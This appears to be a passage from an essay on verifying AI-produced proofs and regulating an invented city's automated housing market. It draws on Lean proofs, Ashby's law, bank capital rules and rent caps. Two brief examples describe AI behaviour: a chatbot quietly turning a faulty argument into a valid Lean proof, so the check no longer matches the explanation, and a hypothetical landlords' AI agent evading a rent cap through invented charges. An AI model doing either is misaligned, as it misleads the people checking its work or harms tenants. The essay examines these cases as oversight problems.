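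A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the explanation published alongside it is right. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that OpenAI's paper and its Lean code contain different arguments, so Lean has not checked the argument in the paper. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI says that its model may have found two separate proofs.

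In a much simpler example of this, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a faulty proof that factorises x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 the first expression equals 1 and the second −1.) They asked a chatbot to translate the argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument was sound. An AI adviser could similarly give the mayor a correct answer, a valid proof of it, and a wrong explanation of why it is true.

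The most extreme case so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November. It is 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish it.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved exactly the right statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted it. Lean has had bugs before, but the same bug is unlikely to appear in checkers written in different languages, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis,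 which fits on one line. One checker verified the whole proof in 28 minutes, according to Xataka.

This is an exception to the pattern of people falling behind, because they have to study the statement and the definitions it uses, and that work doesn't grow when the proof gets longer. However, the check shows only that the hypothesis is true. It didn't depend on people understanding the proof, though they may eventually. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported.

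### What a city could prove

To prove that a system works, someone first has to write a specification, an exact statement of what it must do. Even mathematicians can disagree about what such a statement should be. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, they are still debating whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result answers the original question, although its logic is sound.

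Some public rules are precise enough to check software against. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that researchers in France used this kind of checking to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. The invented city could try to prove that its benefit software never pays a tenant less than the formula specifies. A proof would cover every possible claim, including rare ones that an auditor's sample would almost certainly miss.

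Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, told Superinteressante that verifying a program used to cost ten times as much as building it, so only critical uses such as cryptography justified the expense. AI is changing this quickly. Buzzard had a five-year project to write the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and de Moura says AI did the work in 11 days.

The mayor's main question is harder to put in this form. She wants the total rise in rents after a 1% shock to stay below 3%. If b is the benefit response and c the credit response, the total rise is 1% / (1 − b − c), which is below 3% whenever b + c is less than two thirds. That is easy to prove, but the value of c depends partly on how much more buyers pay for buildings when they can borrow more, and a proof about the bank's software can't establish how buyers behave.

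*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that developers write a mathematical model of the world and a specification, then prove that an AI system's actions are safe according to the model. This could work well for a chemical plant, because engineers know the physics. For a housing market, people would still have to decide whether to believe the model, much as they now decide whether to believe an adviser.

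Many social aims also cannot be stated exactly in a way that everyone would accept. "Rents should be fair" could mean that tenants in similar flats pay the same, or that poorer tenants pay less. A programmer who wrote either version into the specification would be settling a political dispute, and the proof would not show that the dispute had existed.

### Ashby's law

When the council can't prove in advance that rents will stay under control, somebody has to respond as problems arise. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated that a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must counter, a limit he called the law of requisite variety.

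Suppose 20 kinds of shock can hit the city's rents and each needs a different response, but the council has only four responses. However skilled its officials are, the council can bring rents back to its target after at most four kinds of shock. More generally, with D disturbances and R responses, even the best policy leaves at least D / R different outcomes. The council therefore faces at least five possible outcomes instead of the one it wants.

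Under the law, disturbances count separately only if they need different responses. A thermostat can turn up the heating for an open window or a cold night without distinguishing between them. Even with enough responses, the council may choose the wrong one.

Automation can quickly increase the number of situations officials must prepare for. If each agent can be in one of two states, such as lending freely or cautiously, three agents have eight possible combinations and 20 agents have more than a million. To keep up, the council can strengthen the regulator or simplify the system. Strengthening the regulator increasingly means letting AI choose the responses, and officials must then find a way to check the AI. Simplifying the system could mean separating the 20 agents into ten pairs that don't affect each other. Each pair would have four combinations, so officials would need to prepare for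 only 40 situations.

### Simple rules for banks

Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros, then at the Bank of England, argued for simplicity in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Bank regulators, however, had made their rules more complex. Their first international agreement on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, was 30 pages long in 1988, and by 2010 its successor had reached 616 pages.

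Britain also went from one regulator for every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980 to one for every 300 by 2011, but this didn't prevent the financial crisis of 2008.

Haldane and Madouros compared two ways to judge whether a bank has enough capital. The complicated one weights each asset by its risk, which large banks often estimate with their own models. The simple one, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets. Among about 100 large banks, the leverage ratio before the financial crisis better distinguished those that later failed from those that survived. One possible reason is that a complicated rule fits quirks in past data too closely and then does badly when something new happens. They concluded that regulators should not respond to a complex financial system with complex rules.

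The evidence comes from a single crisis, when many of those banks faced no limit on leverage and so had no reason to manipulate the ratio. A limit would create that incentive. Suppose a bank has €4 million in capital and must keep capital equal to 4% of its assets. It may hold €100 million of any assets, so it has a reason to replace safe bonds that pay 2% with risky loans that pay 6%. A second rule requiring capital of 8% against risky loans would limit those loans to €50 million. International regulators have since settled on a similar combination, with a leverage limit as a backstop to the risk-weighted rules.

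### Limits on speed and connection

Stock exchanges simplify their task in an emergency by pausing trading. In the United States, a 7% fall in the main share index during the day stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. Even a very short pause may help, since futures prices began to recover after an automatic five-second halt during the 2010 flash crash.

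Trading halts can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and officials then suspended the rule. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt stopped them.

If rents, benefits and loan terms in the invented city adjusted to each other every week, a 1% shock would raise rents by about 7.5% in the first three months. If a rule allowed changes only once a quarter, rents would take about a year and a half to rise by 5%. They would still eventually rise by 10%, so the rule would only give the council time to find the cause and act on it.

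Limits on connection can reduce the total effect, but they can also cause harm. When a blackout hit about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario in 2003, neighbouring Quebec largely escaped, because its grid connects to the others through links that don't pass on such disturbances. Texas also keeps its grid mostly separate. During a winter storm in 2021 it couldn't import enough electricity, and more than 200 people died.

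The city could cut the link between benefits and market rents by raising benefits once a year in line with wages. Only the credit response would then remain, so a 1% shock would raise rents by about 1.7% in total, or by 2% if the credit response later rose to 0.5. The council would still have to learn which link to cut, but it wouldn't need to know the credit response exactly, because any value below two thirds would keep the total rise under 3%.

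Poor tenants would pay for this simplicity. A tenant in a flat that costs €900 a month would have to find another €15 herself, or €150 if a much larger employer arrived and the initial shock were 10%. The council could keep an emergency fund for such cases, but each exception would restore some of the link the council had cut.

A cap on rent increases would be simpler still, because the council wouldn't have to know why rents were rising. San Francisco extended rent control to more buildings in 1994, and Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian studied the results in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (2019). Tenants in those buildings were more likely to stay in their homes, but their landlords cut the rental housing they offered by 15%, which probably raised rents elsewhere in the city.

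People can also evade a simple rule by doing something it doesn't mention. For decades, American law limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. When market interest rates rose in the 1970s, savers moved their money into money market funds, which worked much like bank accounts but weren't subject to the limit. A landlords' AI agent could respond to a 3% rent cap by charging for furniture, and it could try thousands of other charges in the time a person takes to think of one. Like other limits on automation, a cap would also face pressure from competitors it didn't cover, such as a neighbouring city without one.

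Longer rules are not necessarily harder to evade. Banks that used their own risk models could lower their capital requirements by adjusting the models, and outsiders struggled to tell whether the changes were justified. The council could write its cap to cover everything a tenant pays her landlord, including charges for furniture. A tenant could then compare two bank statements to check whether her landlord had complied, but she would probably need an expert to tell whether the landlord had manipulated a formula with forty factors.
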